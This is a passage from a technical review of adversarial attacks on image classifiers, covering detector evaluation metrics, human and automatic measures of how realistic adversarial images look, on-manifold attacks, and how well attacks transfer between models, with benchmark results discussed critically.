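The same attack was less effective on STL-10, a dataset of larger photographs, where the verifier caught 62.0% at the same false-positive rate. Image size probably explains much of the difference. Spread evenly, an L2 change of 3.0 moves each value of a 32-by-32 colour image by 13.8/255, well above the 8/255 used in training. On STL-10's 96-by-96 images, it moves each value by only 4.6/255, assuming the attack ran at full size.

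Wan and Yang (2026) designed their detector, *VoteAlign*, for low false-positive rates. It protects CLIP and trains partly on the clean images that look most suspicious, since these determine the threshold. It raises an alarm only when three small networks give a high average score and a separate linear classifier agrees. VoteAlign caught 99.97% of successful 40-step PGD attacks with 27 false alarms in 100,000 clean images, or about 270 false alarms a day in the service described above. The best earlier method caught 95.56% with 89 false alarms in 100,000. However, the attacks targeted only the CLIP classifier, so these figures can't be compared with Vashagh and Razavi-Far's, and an adaptive attacker might do much better.

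A low observed false-positive rate is also reliable only if it is measured on enough clean images. Wan and Yang set the threshold for the averaged score so that the actual false-positive rate has only a small, chosen probability of exceeding the target. For a target of 0.1% and a probability of 5%, this requires at least 2,995 clean images, assuming that they are independent and resemble those the detector will process in use.

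A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that its detectors caught at least 98.8% of attacks on ImageNet at every budget tested, but at the largest budget the false-positive rate approached 55%. Definitions of the false-positive rate also vary. Yin and colleagues treat clean images as the positives, so their "false-positive rate" is the share of attacked images that fool the classifier and get past the detector. Swapping the classes and reversing the scores leaves AUC unchanged but changes what both rates mean.

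Some detectors test batches instead of single images. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares the features of a batch of queries with those of known clean images, then shuffles the two groups repeatedly to find how large a difference arises by chance. This fixes the false-alarm rate in advance, so the result to report is power, the share of attacked batches that the test flags. With ten queries per batch and a budget of 4/255, power was close to 100%. But the test can't identify which images in a flagged batch are adversarial, and a harmless change in the kind of images people submit can also trigger an alarm.

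### More than two classes

AUC requires positives and negatives, so when there are many classes, evaluators compute it for one class at a time and treat all the others as negatives. Averaging these values gives a single score, but this score can stay high even when an attack makes the classifier mislabel every input.

Suppose a ten-class classifier gives every attacked image a probability of 0.51 for one wrong class, 0.49 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, with the wrong classes spread evenly. Its accuracy is 0%. For each class, the images that belong to it score 0.49, while one in nine of the other images scores 0.51 and the rest score 0. The AUC for every class is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. AUC is high because it compares scores for the same class across different images, and so doesn't depend on whether the correct class scores highest within each image, as accuracy does.

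When an image can have several correct labels, the attack's goal also affects the AUC. In a test with 15 chest diseases, Pal and colleagues count an attack as successful if the classifier misses every disease present, whatever it predicts for the others. Such an attack lowers the scores of the diseases that are present but needn't raise the scores of absent ones, so it may succeed and still leave some of the ranking intact. They report AUCs of 0.44 to 0.49 in this test.

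A study with many classes should report the AUC and number of positives for each class, as well as the unweighted average and lowest AUC. It should also report accuracy, or error rates at stated thresholds if images have several labels, and explain how the attack's wrong labels are chosen.

Detectors with a separate score for each class also need an AUC computed on their pooled scores. Yin and colleagues train one detector per class and use the one for the class the classifier predicts. Suppose one detector gives a clean image 0.2 and an adversarial image 0.4, and another gives a clean image 0.6 and an adversarial image 0.8, with higher scores meaning more suspicious. Each detector has an AUC of 1, but the pooled AUC is 0.75 because the adversarial image at 0.4 scores below the clean image at 0.6. A single threshold for both detectors would make mistakes that their separate AUCs don't show.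 Vashagh and Razavi-Far avoid this problem by setting a threshold for each predicted class, but this requires enough clean images of every class to set the thresholds reliably.

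## How realistic the adversarial examples are

A detector can catch noise that no person would see and miss a picture that looks fake to anyone. Neither its AUC nor the attack's success rate shows whether an adversarial example is realistic. Papers use that word for at least four properties:

- Closeness: the image differs little from a particular original.
- Looking unmodified: a person who sees the image alone doesn't suspect that anyone has altered it.
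- Likelihood: the image is one that the source of the real data could plausibly have produced.
- Label preservation: people still give the image the label that the attacker claims.

An image can have some of these properties without the others:

| Image | Close | Looks unmodified | Likely | Keeps its label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph with faint PGD noise | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same photograph moved ten pixels to the left | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
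| The same photograph with its grass coloured red | No | No | No | Yes |
| A generated 3 that has turned into a convincing 8 | No | Yes | Yes | No |

A norm budget guarantees only that the adversarial image is close to the original. If the budget is small enough, the image will usually also look unmodified and keep its label, but the noise may still be of a kind that no camera produces. A generative model is meant to produce images that are likely under the data distribution and therefore look unmodified. It doesn't keep the image close to an original unless the attacker adds a loss term for that, and conditioning on a class makes the right label probable but doesn't guarantee it.

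### How visible a budget is

People can't see perturbations at the smallest budgets in common use. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports a user study with faces in which volunteers who had to find the perturbed image did no better than chance at a budget of 4/255.

At a perturbation limit of 16/255, visibility depends on the attack. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared four attacks at this limit on models that process both images and text. Ten participants each saw ten images from every attack and picked the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two. These rates rank the attacks by visibility but don't measure how often people would detect them, because all 40 images were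 adversarial and participants had to pick half, which makes the rates average about 50% however visible the noise is.

How visible an attack is also depends on the target model. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) points out that visible artefacts appear when an attack has to fool a robust network reliably. An attack that is invisible on an undefended network may therefore be visible on a defended one.

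### Whether people keep the label

Khormali, Nyang and Mohaisen (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with an Optimized Quality*, tested label preservation on its own. Their attack alters only the small share of pixels that most affect the classifier's output. Seventy people labelled ten adversarial images from each of four datasets. They chose the correct label for 94.4% of CIFAR-10 images, 92.5% of MNIST digits, 88.8% of clothing images and 73.6% of traffic signs.

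Khormali and colleagues attribute the last figure to unfamiliar signs, which is plausible because there were 43 possible labels and 16 participants gave up on that part. But the participants labelled only adversarial images, so the study can't separate the effect of the attack from ordinary confusion. Song and colleagues avoided this problem by having workers label normal MNIST digits as well.

*Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) measured label preservation and apparent realism separately. The attack adjusts the inputs of StyleGAN, a GAN that makes detailed images. Three workers labelled each of 4,800 adversarial images, and their majority vote matched the intended label 99.2% of the time. Workers who were asked whether images were real or generated judged 74.3% of the images from one version of the attack to be real and 70.8% from the other, compared with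 74.7% of StyleGAN's ordinary images. The attack therefore lowered this rate by less than four percentage points, so most of the images that looked fake would probably have looked fake without it.

Diffusion attacks can be less dependable because strong guidance may produce examples that no longer belong to the intended class. Yu and colleagues attribute this to guidance pushing the model towards difficult or rare cases, where class conditioning is less reliable.

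### LPIPS and Fréchet distance

Human studies are slow and cost money, so many papers report automatic measures instead. Two of the most common compare quite different things.

LPIPS compares one image with its original. Both images go through a pretrained network, which produces a list of activations at each position p of each layer ℓ. After scaling every list to length one, call it φ(x) for the original and φ(x′) for the adversarial image. Then

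LPIPS(x, x′) = Σ_ℓ average over p of ‖ w_ℓ · (φ_ℓp(x) − φ_ℓp(x′)) ‖²

where the multiplication by the weights w_ℓ goes entry by entry. The developers of LPIPS fitted these weights to people's judgements of which of two distorted images was closer to a reference. Identical images score 0.

LPIPS measures how far an image is from its original, and it agrees with human judgement better than pixel norms do. A high score doesn't mean that the image looks fake. If an attacker replaces a beach with a convincing forest, the LPIPS distance is large, but a person who never saw the beach may not suspect anything.

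Fréchet distance compares two sets of images. A network turns every image into a list of features, and the evaluator fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each set. If m and m′ are the two lists of average features and S and S′ the covariance matrices, which describe how the features vary together, the distance is

‖m − m′‖² + Tr( S + S′ − 2(SS′)^½ )

where Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature this reduces to (m − m′)² + (s − s′)², where s and s′ are standard deviations. If the feature has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in real images, and 6 and 1 in adversarial ones, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2. The best-known version, FID, takes its features from an Inception network.

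This is a rough measure of likelihood for the set as a whole. It doesn't need pairs of images, so it also works for images generated from scratch, but it can't identify which images look wrong. It ignores labels. It also depends on the mix of images, so a hundred unmodified photographs of dogs would score as far from a set that covers all of ImageNet, even though each photograph is realistic.

When an attack changes an image through an autoencoder, the autoencoder itself can cause part of the measured distance from the original. *Latent Transfer Attack* reports that passing photographs through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and back without an attack gives an average LPIPS of 0.118 and an FID of 34.6, compared with 0.235 and 96.9 for the full attack. The same experiments show a trade-off between image quality and attack success. Removing the step that periodically smooths the change to the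 latent code raises the average success rate from 89.9% to 98.2%, but also raises LPIPS to 0.381.

### The SCOOTER study

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), the most careful human study of unrestricted attacks, defines an unrestricted adversarial example as a changed version of a correctly classified image that people label the same as the original, that the model misclassifies, and whose average human rating for how modified it looks is within a tolerance of the average for real images. Because those real images come from the same source as the original, an adversarial version of an old, badly lit ImageNet picture can still qualify if it looks old and badly lit.

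The experiment had 346 participants, each assigned to one of six attacks. They first had to pass a colour blindness test and show they could distinguish edited from unedited images. They then rated 50 real photographs and 50 adversarial images, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Most saw no original next to its altered version, because the software drew the two sets independently. Six further images were used as attention checks.

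The attacks targeted a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against L-infinity changes of up to 4/255. The real images were 2,966 ImageNet photographs that this network classified correctly with high confidence. Fazlija and colleagues had removed pictures with filters, borders and other signs of editing, which participants might have reported as modifications.

Three of the attacks change colours. SemAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image, cAdv recolours it with a neural network, and Natural Color Fool gives each region colours that are common for that kind of object. The others are the diffusion attacks DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA. The results were:

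| Attack | Success rate | Mean rating, modified | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

To pass, an attack needed a gap that was demonstrably smaller than 0.2. Fazlija and colleagues based this margin on how much the average rating of real photographs varied between simulated groups of participants. They used an equivalence test, which assumes that the gap is larger than the margin unless the data rule this out. Finding no significant difference wouldn't have been enough, because a study with too few participants would often find none.

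None of the six attacks passed the equivalence test. Failing such a test doesn't normally prove a difference, but here the smallest gap was more than five times the margin. The p-values for the hypothesis that real images rate more than 0.2 higher all round to 1.000, so a test in the opposite direction would have been clearly significant. A seventh experiment tested an attack that uses surrogate models. This attack also failed, with a slightly smaller gap of 1.01, and it fooled the target on only 3.6% of the photographs.

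The ratings of real photographs also varied, from 0.59 to 1.03, although all the photographs came from the same collection. Participants who saw AdvPP's subtler changes became more suspicious of all the images and took about 23 minutes, compared with the 18 or 19 minutes typical of the first four experiments. The gap between the ratings of real and modified images within a row is therefore a fairer measure than the modified images' rating alone.

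In Fazlija and colleagues' table, the attacks that succeed more often tend to produce images that people rate as looking more modified (rank correlation −0.83), although the paper concludes that the two don't correlate. Six attacks are too few to be sure, but this fits the trade-off in *Latent Transfer Attack*. Each attack also ran at the settings from its original paper, so a milder version of Natural Color Fool might look better and succeed less often. In addition, people rated only images that had fooled the network. For AdvPP, these were about 241 of the 2,966, probably the ones that needed the least change.

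Participants never had to say what an image showed, so the study didn't test the first condition of its own definition. This matters most for ACA, whose outputs Fazlija and colleagues describe as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals. Some of its successful attacks may be images that people would also label differently from the originals.

The test is harder than those in most attack papers because small changes rarely fool the robust target. The ratings would probably be higher for attacks on an undefended network. Results from crowd workers may also not apply to specialists, such as radiologists reading mammograms.

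### Why the automatic measures preferred the worst images

Fazlija and colleagues also ranked the six attacks by eight automatic measures and combined the rankings. Natural Color Fool came first by a wide margin, although people found its images the least convincing. AdvPP came second to last. On Fréchet distance alone, where lower is better, Natural Color Fool scored 147 and AdvPP scored 1,865.

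Much of this difference is probably due to the number of images. Natural Color Fool fooled the network on about 2,700 photographs, so its set covers nearly the same scenes as the real one. AdvPP's 241 images can't include all of the nearly 1,000 classes, and even 241 unaltered photographs would have been some distance from the full set. A set of 241 images is also too small to estimate a covariance matrix for several hundred features. Two of the other measures, recall and coverage, also favour an attack with more successes because they measure how much of the real set the adversarial images represent.

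Kernel distance, another way to compare two sets of features, is less sensitive to the number of images. SemAdv and AdvPP took the top two places both on this measure and in human ratings. A simple improvement would be to compare each attack's images only with their own originals and to use the same number of images for every attack.

Measures that compare each image with its original did little better. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 of these, including LPIPS, against the average human rating of each image. TOPIQ, the most consistent, had a correlation of 0.46 for SemAdv but a slightly negative one for cAdv. For AdvPP, no measure had a correlation above 0.10. This poor agreement is not very surprising, because the measures used the original image, which participants usually didn't have.

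GPT-4o, a model from 2024, also rated the images on the same scale. It gave negative ratings to 89% to 95% of the images from four attacks, but to only 29% of AdvPP's. Rating all 2,966 photographs this way would cost about $5, compared with about £215 for a human study. GPT-4o is therefore useful for rejecting obviously unrealistic attacks early, but humans still need to rate any attack that passes.

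### Human ratings of both kinds of attack

SCOOTER included no norm-bounded attack, so it can't show whether gradient-based or generative attacks look more realistic. Song and colleagues compared PGD with a GAN search, and the results favoured the GAN, but they used only small images. In several other studies, people evaluated both gradient-based attacks and attacks that generate or edit content.

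*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), which introduced cAdv, showed 598 workers pairs of real and adversarial images for three seconds and asked which was realistic. *SemanticAdv* (2019), a different attack from SemAdv, edits features of a face such as hair colour. Its 77 participants also compared each adversarial image with its original. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020) hides an attack in a natural-looking style, such as rust or dirt, and asked 130 people whether single images looked natural. *Latent Transfer Attack* asked eight people whether single images were original or modified. The shares of adversarial images that people accepted as real or natural were:

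| Study | Gradient-based attacks | Generated or edited content |
|---|---|---|
| *Semantic Manipulation* (50% is chance) | Iterated FGSM: 50.6%; Carlini and Wagner: 49.7% | Colour: 42.7–47.6%; texture: 40.6–43.3% |
| *SemanticAdv* (50% is chance) | Carlini and Wagner: 30.3% | Face edits: 39.1% |
| *Adversarial Camouflage* | PGD: 77.3% | Style: 80.7% |
| *Latent Transfer Attack* (clean images: 91.5%) | GI-FGSM: 19.2%; P2FA: 11.5% | DiffAttack: 57.0%; its own attack: 19.0% |

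Images produced by Carlini and Wagner's attack were indistinguishable from real ones in *Semantic Manipulation* but easy to spot in *SemanticAdv*, probably because the second experiment required larger changes. *Semantic Manipulation* used the attack on an ordinary ResNet-50 with full access to the model, where a tiny change is enough. The images in *SemanticAdv* came from an experiment against an online face-recognition service, with a strict threshold for accepting two faces as the same person.

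A realistic image may be a weak attack. The norm-bounded images in *Semantic Manipulation* fooled an adversarially trained network about 1.4% of the time, while cAdv's less realistic images fooled it 10% to 19% of the time. SCOOTER later gave cAdv's images the second-lowest rating of the six attacks, so the same method can produce images that look nearly real when it attacks an ordinary network and obviously altered when it attacks a robust one.

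Fair comparisons hold either the perturbation budget or the success rate constant. *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability* (2023), which introduced Diff-PGD, compared it with PGD at the same budget of 16/255. In its survey, 87 people marked the images they found realistic. They chose Diff-PGD's images more often than PGD's, though the survey used only ten photographs.

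*Latent Transfer Attack* allows a rough comparison of realism between attacks with similar success rates. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, GI-FGSM and DiffAttack both fooled eight other networks about 46% of the time on average. Eight people then judged the images, and they accepted 19% of GI-FGSM's and 57% of DiffAttack's as original. The paper calls this study only a "directional signal". This result favours DiffAttack, but it doesn't show that diffusion produces more realistic images in general. The paper's own latent attack looked no better than GI-FGSM, although it fooled other networks far more often.

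### On and off the data manifold

Defenders have a different reason to care whether an adversarial example is likely, because its likelihood may affect what a network learns from it. An image has many more pixels than ways in which it can plausibly vary. For example, if a printed letter can move, slant, shrink and turn, six numbers describe all its versions, although the picture has 784 pixels. The versions form a curved, six-dimensional surface, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible pictures. Most points near it are pictures of the letter with some noise added.

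Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, used this kind of letter to test whether adversarial examples leave the manifold. They made the images from 1,000 fonts, so they knew the manifold exactly. When they searched for the image on the manifold nearest to each PGD adversarial example, they almost always found the original image. PGD had therefore moved the images off the manifold at nearly a right angle.

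Stutz and colleagues suggest that leaving the manifold is the easiest way to fool a well-trained classifier. The right angle alone is weak evidence for this, because random noise would leave the manifold at nearly the same angle. Only six of 784 independent directions run along the manifold, so a random change of length 1 would end up about 0.996 from it. PGD's change differs from noise in that it fools the classifier.

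They then restricted the attack to the manifold. With an encoder that turns an image into a code z and a decoder dec that turns codes into images, they solved

maximise L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y) subject to ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η

The attack runs projected gradient descent (PGD) on a latent code. Real datasets required learning the manifold, with a separate generative model trained for each class to keep the label fixed. In some examples, the attack removed the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. Such adversarial examples existed but were much harder to find than ordinary ones.

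Stutz and colleagues argue that an adversarial example on the manifold is an ordinary error, because it could have appeared in the test set. To test this, they varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. More data lowered both the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks, but it barely changed the success rate of ordinary PGD unless the network had adversarial training.

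The results suggest that two kinds of adversarial training do different jobs:

- Training on PGD examples protects against pixel noise. It also makes the task harder, because the network has to learn about patterns that never occur in real images. In the experiment with letters, it needed 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of normal training.
- Training on manifold examples lowers the ordinary test error, especially when data is scarce, but isn't a substitute for protection against pixel noise. Mixing the two kinds of example gave better accuracy and less robustness to PGD than using PGD examples alone.

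This helps explain how generated images can fool networks with adversarial training. PGD examples train a network on small steps off the manifold, while a generative attack can move far along it, so the attack's success rate partly measures the target's accuracy on unusual but genuine images.

Stutz and colleagues used these findings to challenge earlier claims that a network can't be both robust and accurate. Dimitris Tsipras and others had proved that the two goals conflict on an artificial dataset, but Stutz and colleagues object that the attacker in that proof can change the true label. Another study had found the conflict by comparing different ImageNet networks, so it is unclear whether architecture or accuracy was responsible for the differences in robustness.

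Their experiments show that extra data can make a fixed network more accurate without making it less robust, but not that robustness is easy to achieve. The defended models on RobustBench still lose several points of accuracy on average, and collecting twice as much data is much harder for photographs than for computer-generated letters.

It's also unclear how far the manifold argument applies beyond small images. Nobody knows the true manifold of photographs, so an attack described as staying on it only stays close to a generative model's approximation. Even in the original study, the approximation for clothing was too inaccurate for training on it to help much, although training on adversarially rotated, shifted and stretched images did help. Most of the supposed manifold examples of faces weren't very realistic.

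Gradient-based attacks can produce meaningless noise, but against an adversarially trained network they may produce recognizable features of the target class, as in Zhang and colleagues' samples.

### Tables and network traffic

For data other than images, realism may depend less on appearance than on whether the record is possible. For example, a record of network traffic might list 10 packets, 5,000 bytes in total and an average packet size of 500 bytes. If PGD changes only the average, to 530, the change is small but makes the record impossible, which one line of code can detect. Other rules forbid half a packet, or a minimum that exceeds the average. The attacker may also be unable to control some fields, such as the size of a server's replies. A valid attack therefore has to change only the fields the attacker controls, recompute everything that depends on them, and preserve the traffic's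 function. Staying within a norm budget doesn't guarantee any of these conditions. A generative model may learn that the fields are related, but its output needs the same checks because even a slightly wrong total breaks the rule.

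## How well the attacks transfer to other models

A realistic-looking adversarial example may still fail to fool the target model. An attacker without access to that model has to create the example on a surrogate model and rely on it transferring to the target. In recent tests, transfer success rates range from almost zero to above 90%, and whether an attack is gradient-based or generative explains little of that variation.

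### Why adversarial examples transfer

One explanation for transfer is that different models use the same features. A dataset contains many patterns, called non-robust features, that help predict the label but that a small change to the image can erase or reverse. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that models trained on the same data tend to exploit similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses them for one model often reverses them for another. The models needn't be of the same kind. According to *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020), researchers have also observed transfer in logistic regression, support vector machines and decision trees.

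Another explanation is that different models have similar decision boundaries. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* that two models' boundaries lie close together in arbitrary directions, not only in adversarial ones. On average, the gap between the boundaries was smaller than the distance from an image to either of them. If, in some direction, the surrogate's boundary is 1.0 away from the image and the target's is 1.3 away, a change of 1.1 fools only the surrogate, while a change of 1.4 fools both. A minimum-distance attack that stops just past the surrogate's boundary is therefore a poor choice for transfer.

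Tramèr and colleagues also estimated that the adversarial directions around an image span a space of about 25 dimensions, and that two models share a significant fraction of it. The survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) notes that this estimate comes from MNIST, so it may not hold for photographs.

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) argues that transfer depends only on where the models' decision boundaries lie. For a single adversarial example this is true almost by definition, since the example transfers if the target model's boundary separates it from the original input. The claim doesn't rule out shared features, which could be why the boundaries lie close together.

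If similar models share adversarial examples, a measure of similarity should predict transfer. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on convolutional networks with the alignment score that Nakka and Salzmann had used to choose which layer to attack. A decision tree predicted transfer success with more than 90% accuracy, but only for black-box attacks and Carlini and Wagner's attack, and the results varied between subsets of the data. Nakka and Salzmann attack the middle layers because they found them similar, but Klause and Bunzel found that the middle layers diverged and the early layers were the most alike.

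### Overfitting to the surrogate

More gradient steps can make transfer worse. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, replacing one FGSM step with ten smaller ones roughly doubled the attack's success rate on the surrogate, a ResNet-50, but lowered it from 54.6% to 36.5% on VGG-16, another convolutional network.

The likely reason is the limited perturbation budget. Under an L-infinity limit, each pixel's value can change by at most ε. The first steps mostly follow large-scale trends in the loss, which other networks may share. Later steps exploit details of the surrogate, and a pixel changed to suit those details can't also change in the direction that would fool other networks. The attack overfits to the surrogate, much as a classifier trained for too long on too little data overfits to that data.

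**Momentum** makes the attack follow directions that persist over several steps. It keeps a running total g of past gradients:

g ← μ · g + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁, then x ← Π( x + α · sign(g) )

Dividing by the L1 norm gives every gradient the same total size, and μ sets how quickly the influence of old gradients fades. Suppose μ = 1 and the scaled gradients for one pixel over three steps are 4, 3 and −2. Iterated FGSM uses the sign of the current gradient, so it moves the pixel up, up and down. The momentum attack uses the sign of the running total, which is 4, 7 and then 5, so it moves the pixel up each time.

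Other attacks also average over points near the current image. GRA computes gradients at several of these points and reduces the effect of pixels whose gradient keeps changing sign. MEF looks for a region where the loss is high everywhere. If the target's loss surface resembles the surrogate's but is slightly shifted, an image at a broad maximum on the surrogate will probably still have a high loss on the target, while an image at a narrow maximum may not.

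**Input transformations** make the perturbation work on altered copies of the image. The attacker maximises the average of L(f(T(x + δ)), y) over random transformations T. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* describes three early versions:

- DIM resizes and pads the image at random. Using this more often improves transfer and costs a little success on the surrogate.
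- TIM looks for a perturbation that works when the image shifts, because different networks rely on different regions. In practice, the attacker only has to blur the gradient.
- SIM divides the pixel values by 2, 4, 8 and so on. These darker copies hardly change the loss, so each acts like another surrogate.

In the benchmark, adding DIM to the momentum attack raised the average success rate from 38.3% to 49.6%. TIM barely changed the average but raised the success rate against DiffPure, a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model, from 13.3% to 32.3%.

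**Feature-level losses** replace the final scores with activations in the middle of the surrogate. FIA, for example, minimises

Σₖ wₖ · aₖ(x′)

where aₖ(x′) is the k-th activation and wₖ estimates how much it supports the correct class. FIA computes the weights from gradients averaged over randomly masked copies of the image, so that they depend less on accidental details. A later attack, BFA, also tries to separate features peculiar to the surrogate from ones that other networks share. The choice of weights matters a great deal: FIA averaged about 40%, hardly better than momentum alone, while BFA averaged 71.6%.

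### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues' benchmark, published in February 2026, uses 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, an L-infinity budget of 16/255 and, unless stated otherwise, ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The targets are four convolutional networks (including ResNet-50), four transformers and five defences. One defence is an adversarially trained network, one adds random noise and three clean the image before classifying it.

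| Attack | All 13 models | Without ResNet-50 | Vision transformer (ViT) | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | 27.7% | 21.7% | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| With momentum | 38.3% | 33.1% | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| GRA (averaged gradients) | 67.9% | 65.4% | 46.3% | 49.7% |
| BFA (feature loss) | 71.6% | 68.9% | 52.7% | 44.6% |
| DRA (retuned surrogate) | 86.4% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 70.8% |
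| OPS (transformations) | 91.2% | 90.4% | 90.6% | 60.9% |
| GE-AdvGAN (generator) | 52.2% | 50.9% | 18.1% | 41.2% |
| LTP (generator) | 75.1% | 73.0% | 53.5% | 41.1% |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 48.2% | 44.5% | 30.7% | 45.7% |

The second column is recalculated from the rates for individual models. (For BFA, those rates average 71.1%, slightly below the printed 71.6%.)

The transfer scores of gradient-based and generative attacks overlap almost completely. The generative attacks range from below GRA to above BFA, and several gradient-based attacks beat all of them. An attack's objective seems to matter more than how it produces the image. LTP trains a generator to disrupt the surrogate's intermediate features, BFA does something similar by changing pixels directly, and their average scores differ by less than four points. GE-AdvGAN also trains a generator, but its loss uses the surrogate's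 final output, and its average is 23 points lower than LTP's.

The choice of surrogate can matter even more. DRA fine-tunes ResNet-50 so that its gradients point towards images that are either more typical or less typical of a class, judged by the real data. The attack follows these gradients to make an image less typical of its class, which should also affect the predictions of other good classifiers. With the default momentum attack, fine-tuning the surrogate raised success on the ViT from 14.5% to 75.3%. Using four ordinary convolutional networks together as surrogates raised it only to 32.2%.

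### What the averages leave out

Including the surrogate in the average favours attacks that overfit to it. Leaving out the surrogate, ResNet-50, lowers the average for iterated FGSM by six points and for DRA by less than one, but the order of the nine attacks in the table stays the same.

Errors on clean images have a larger effect. The benchmark counts every adversarial image that the target misclassifies, including those it got wrong before the attack. On the adversarially trained model, most attacks score close to 40%, and the lowest score of any untargeted attack is 38.4%. Such different attacks are unlikely to be equally effective by chance, so the model probably misclassifies nearly 40% of the images without any attack.

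Wang and colleagues don't give the model's clean error (its error rate without an attack), but 40% would be ordinary. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained a ResNet-50 with a clean error of 39.4% on ImageNet's validation images. If the benchmark's model has a clean error of 39%, then LTP, at 41.1%, fooled it on only about 3% of the images it had classified correctly, and DRA, at 70.8%, fooled it on about 52%.

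Errors on clean images may also explain most of the low scores on ordinary networks. Pan and colleagues tested IDATA on the same kind of dataset and report that a ViT misclassified 6.3% of clean images. Iterated FGSM's 7.5% score on the ViT therefore probably includes very few successful attacks, although the two papers may have used different versions of the network.

Generators have an advantage because they train on thousands of photographs, while iterated FGSM uses only one. A pattern that fools the surrogate on thousands of photographs is less likely to depend on the details of any single one. Some gradient attacks also benefit from extra data, such as DRA, which needs training images to retune its surrogate. But OPS, which scores highest, needs only the image being attacked and an ordinary network.

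It is also unclear whether every generator used ResNet-50 as its surrogate. DSVA trains its generator on features from two self-supervised transformers. An attack normally does best on its own surrogate, but DSVA fooled VGG-16 90.3% of the time and ResNet-50 only 68.0%. GE-AdvGAN shows almost the same pattern.

DiffAttack changes latent codes and has no pixel budget of its own, and the benchmark's description includes no step that limits DiffAttack's pixel changes to 16/255. Its changes may therefore be larger or less visible than those of the other attacks, so its 48.2% result doesn't establish whether diffusion helps or hurts transfer under equal conditions.

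The attacks also use different amounts of computation, because GRA and many transformation attacks compute several gradients in each iteration. Wang and colleagues recommend that papers report this computation. They warn against comparing categories of attack directly, because attackers can combine methods from different categories. For example, most of the feature attacks already include momentum.

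Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, avoid two of these problems. They use 500 images that every model classifies correctly, and leave the surrogate out of the average. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, the average success on three newer networks was:

| Attack | 16/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% |
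| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% |

All four attacks still fooled ResNet-50 at least 96% of the time at 4/255, so the searches worked. The high transfer rates in the literature therefore depend heavily on a perturbation budget large enough that the noise is often visible.

### Robust surrogates

Changing the surrogate model can improve transfer as much as changing the attack. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran plain PGD on an adversarially trained Swin transformer instead of ResNet-50, average success on the same three networks rose from 6.2% to 78.3%. One of the three was an ordinary Swin of the same size, but success on each of the other two also exceeded 65%.

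Awad and colleagues studied this more systematically in December 2025. They adversarially trained 36 architectures with a budget of 2/255 and compared them with normally trained versions. The transfer test used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, with both versions of each. They attacked 2,000 ImageNet images at a budget of 16/255 with MIG, a momentum attack that averages gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph.

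| Surrogates | Targets | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Approximate success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Robust | Ordinary | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Ordinary | Robust | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |
| Robust | Robust | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |

The last column divides the drop in accuracy by clean accuracy. Examples made with robust surrogates transferred better, by 8 points on ordinary targets and 55 on robust ones. The paper's warning that robust models make better surrogates therefore applies mainly to attacks on other robust models.

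An ordinary surrogate worked better than a robust one when its architecture was closely related to the target's. Attacks made on the ordinary DenseNet-121 transferred better to the ordinary DenseNet-201 than attacks made on the robust DenseNet-121, and the same was true of EfficientNet-B0 with EfficientNet-B7 and ViT-Tiny with ViT-Base. The two networks in each of these pairs probably share even the details to which an attack overfits. But the robust surrogate worked better in 27 of the 32 pairs with ordinary targets, so it is the better choice for an attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture.

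Awad and colleagues attribute the effect to the image features the networks rely on. In a photograph of an ostrich, the most important pixels for the robust DenseNet were those forming the head, body and legs. The ordinary version relied more on feather texture and patches of background. Many networks rely on the bird's shape, so an attack that disrupts it should transfer. This fits the shared-feature explanation, but a few example images can't establish the cause.

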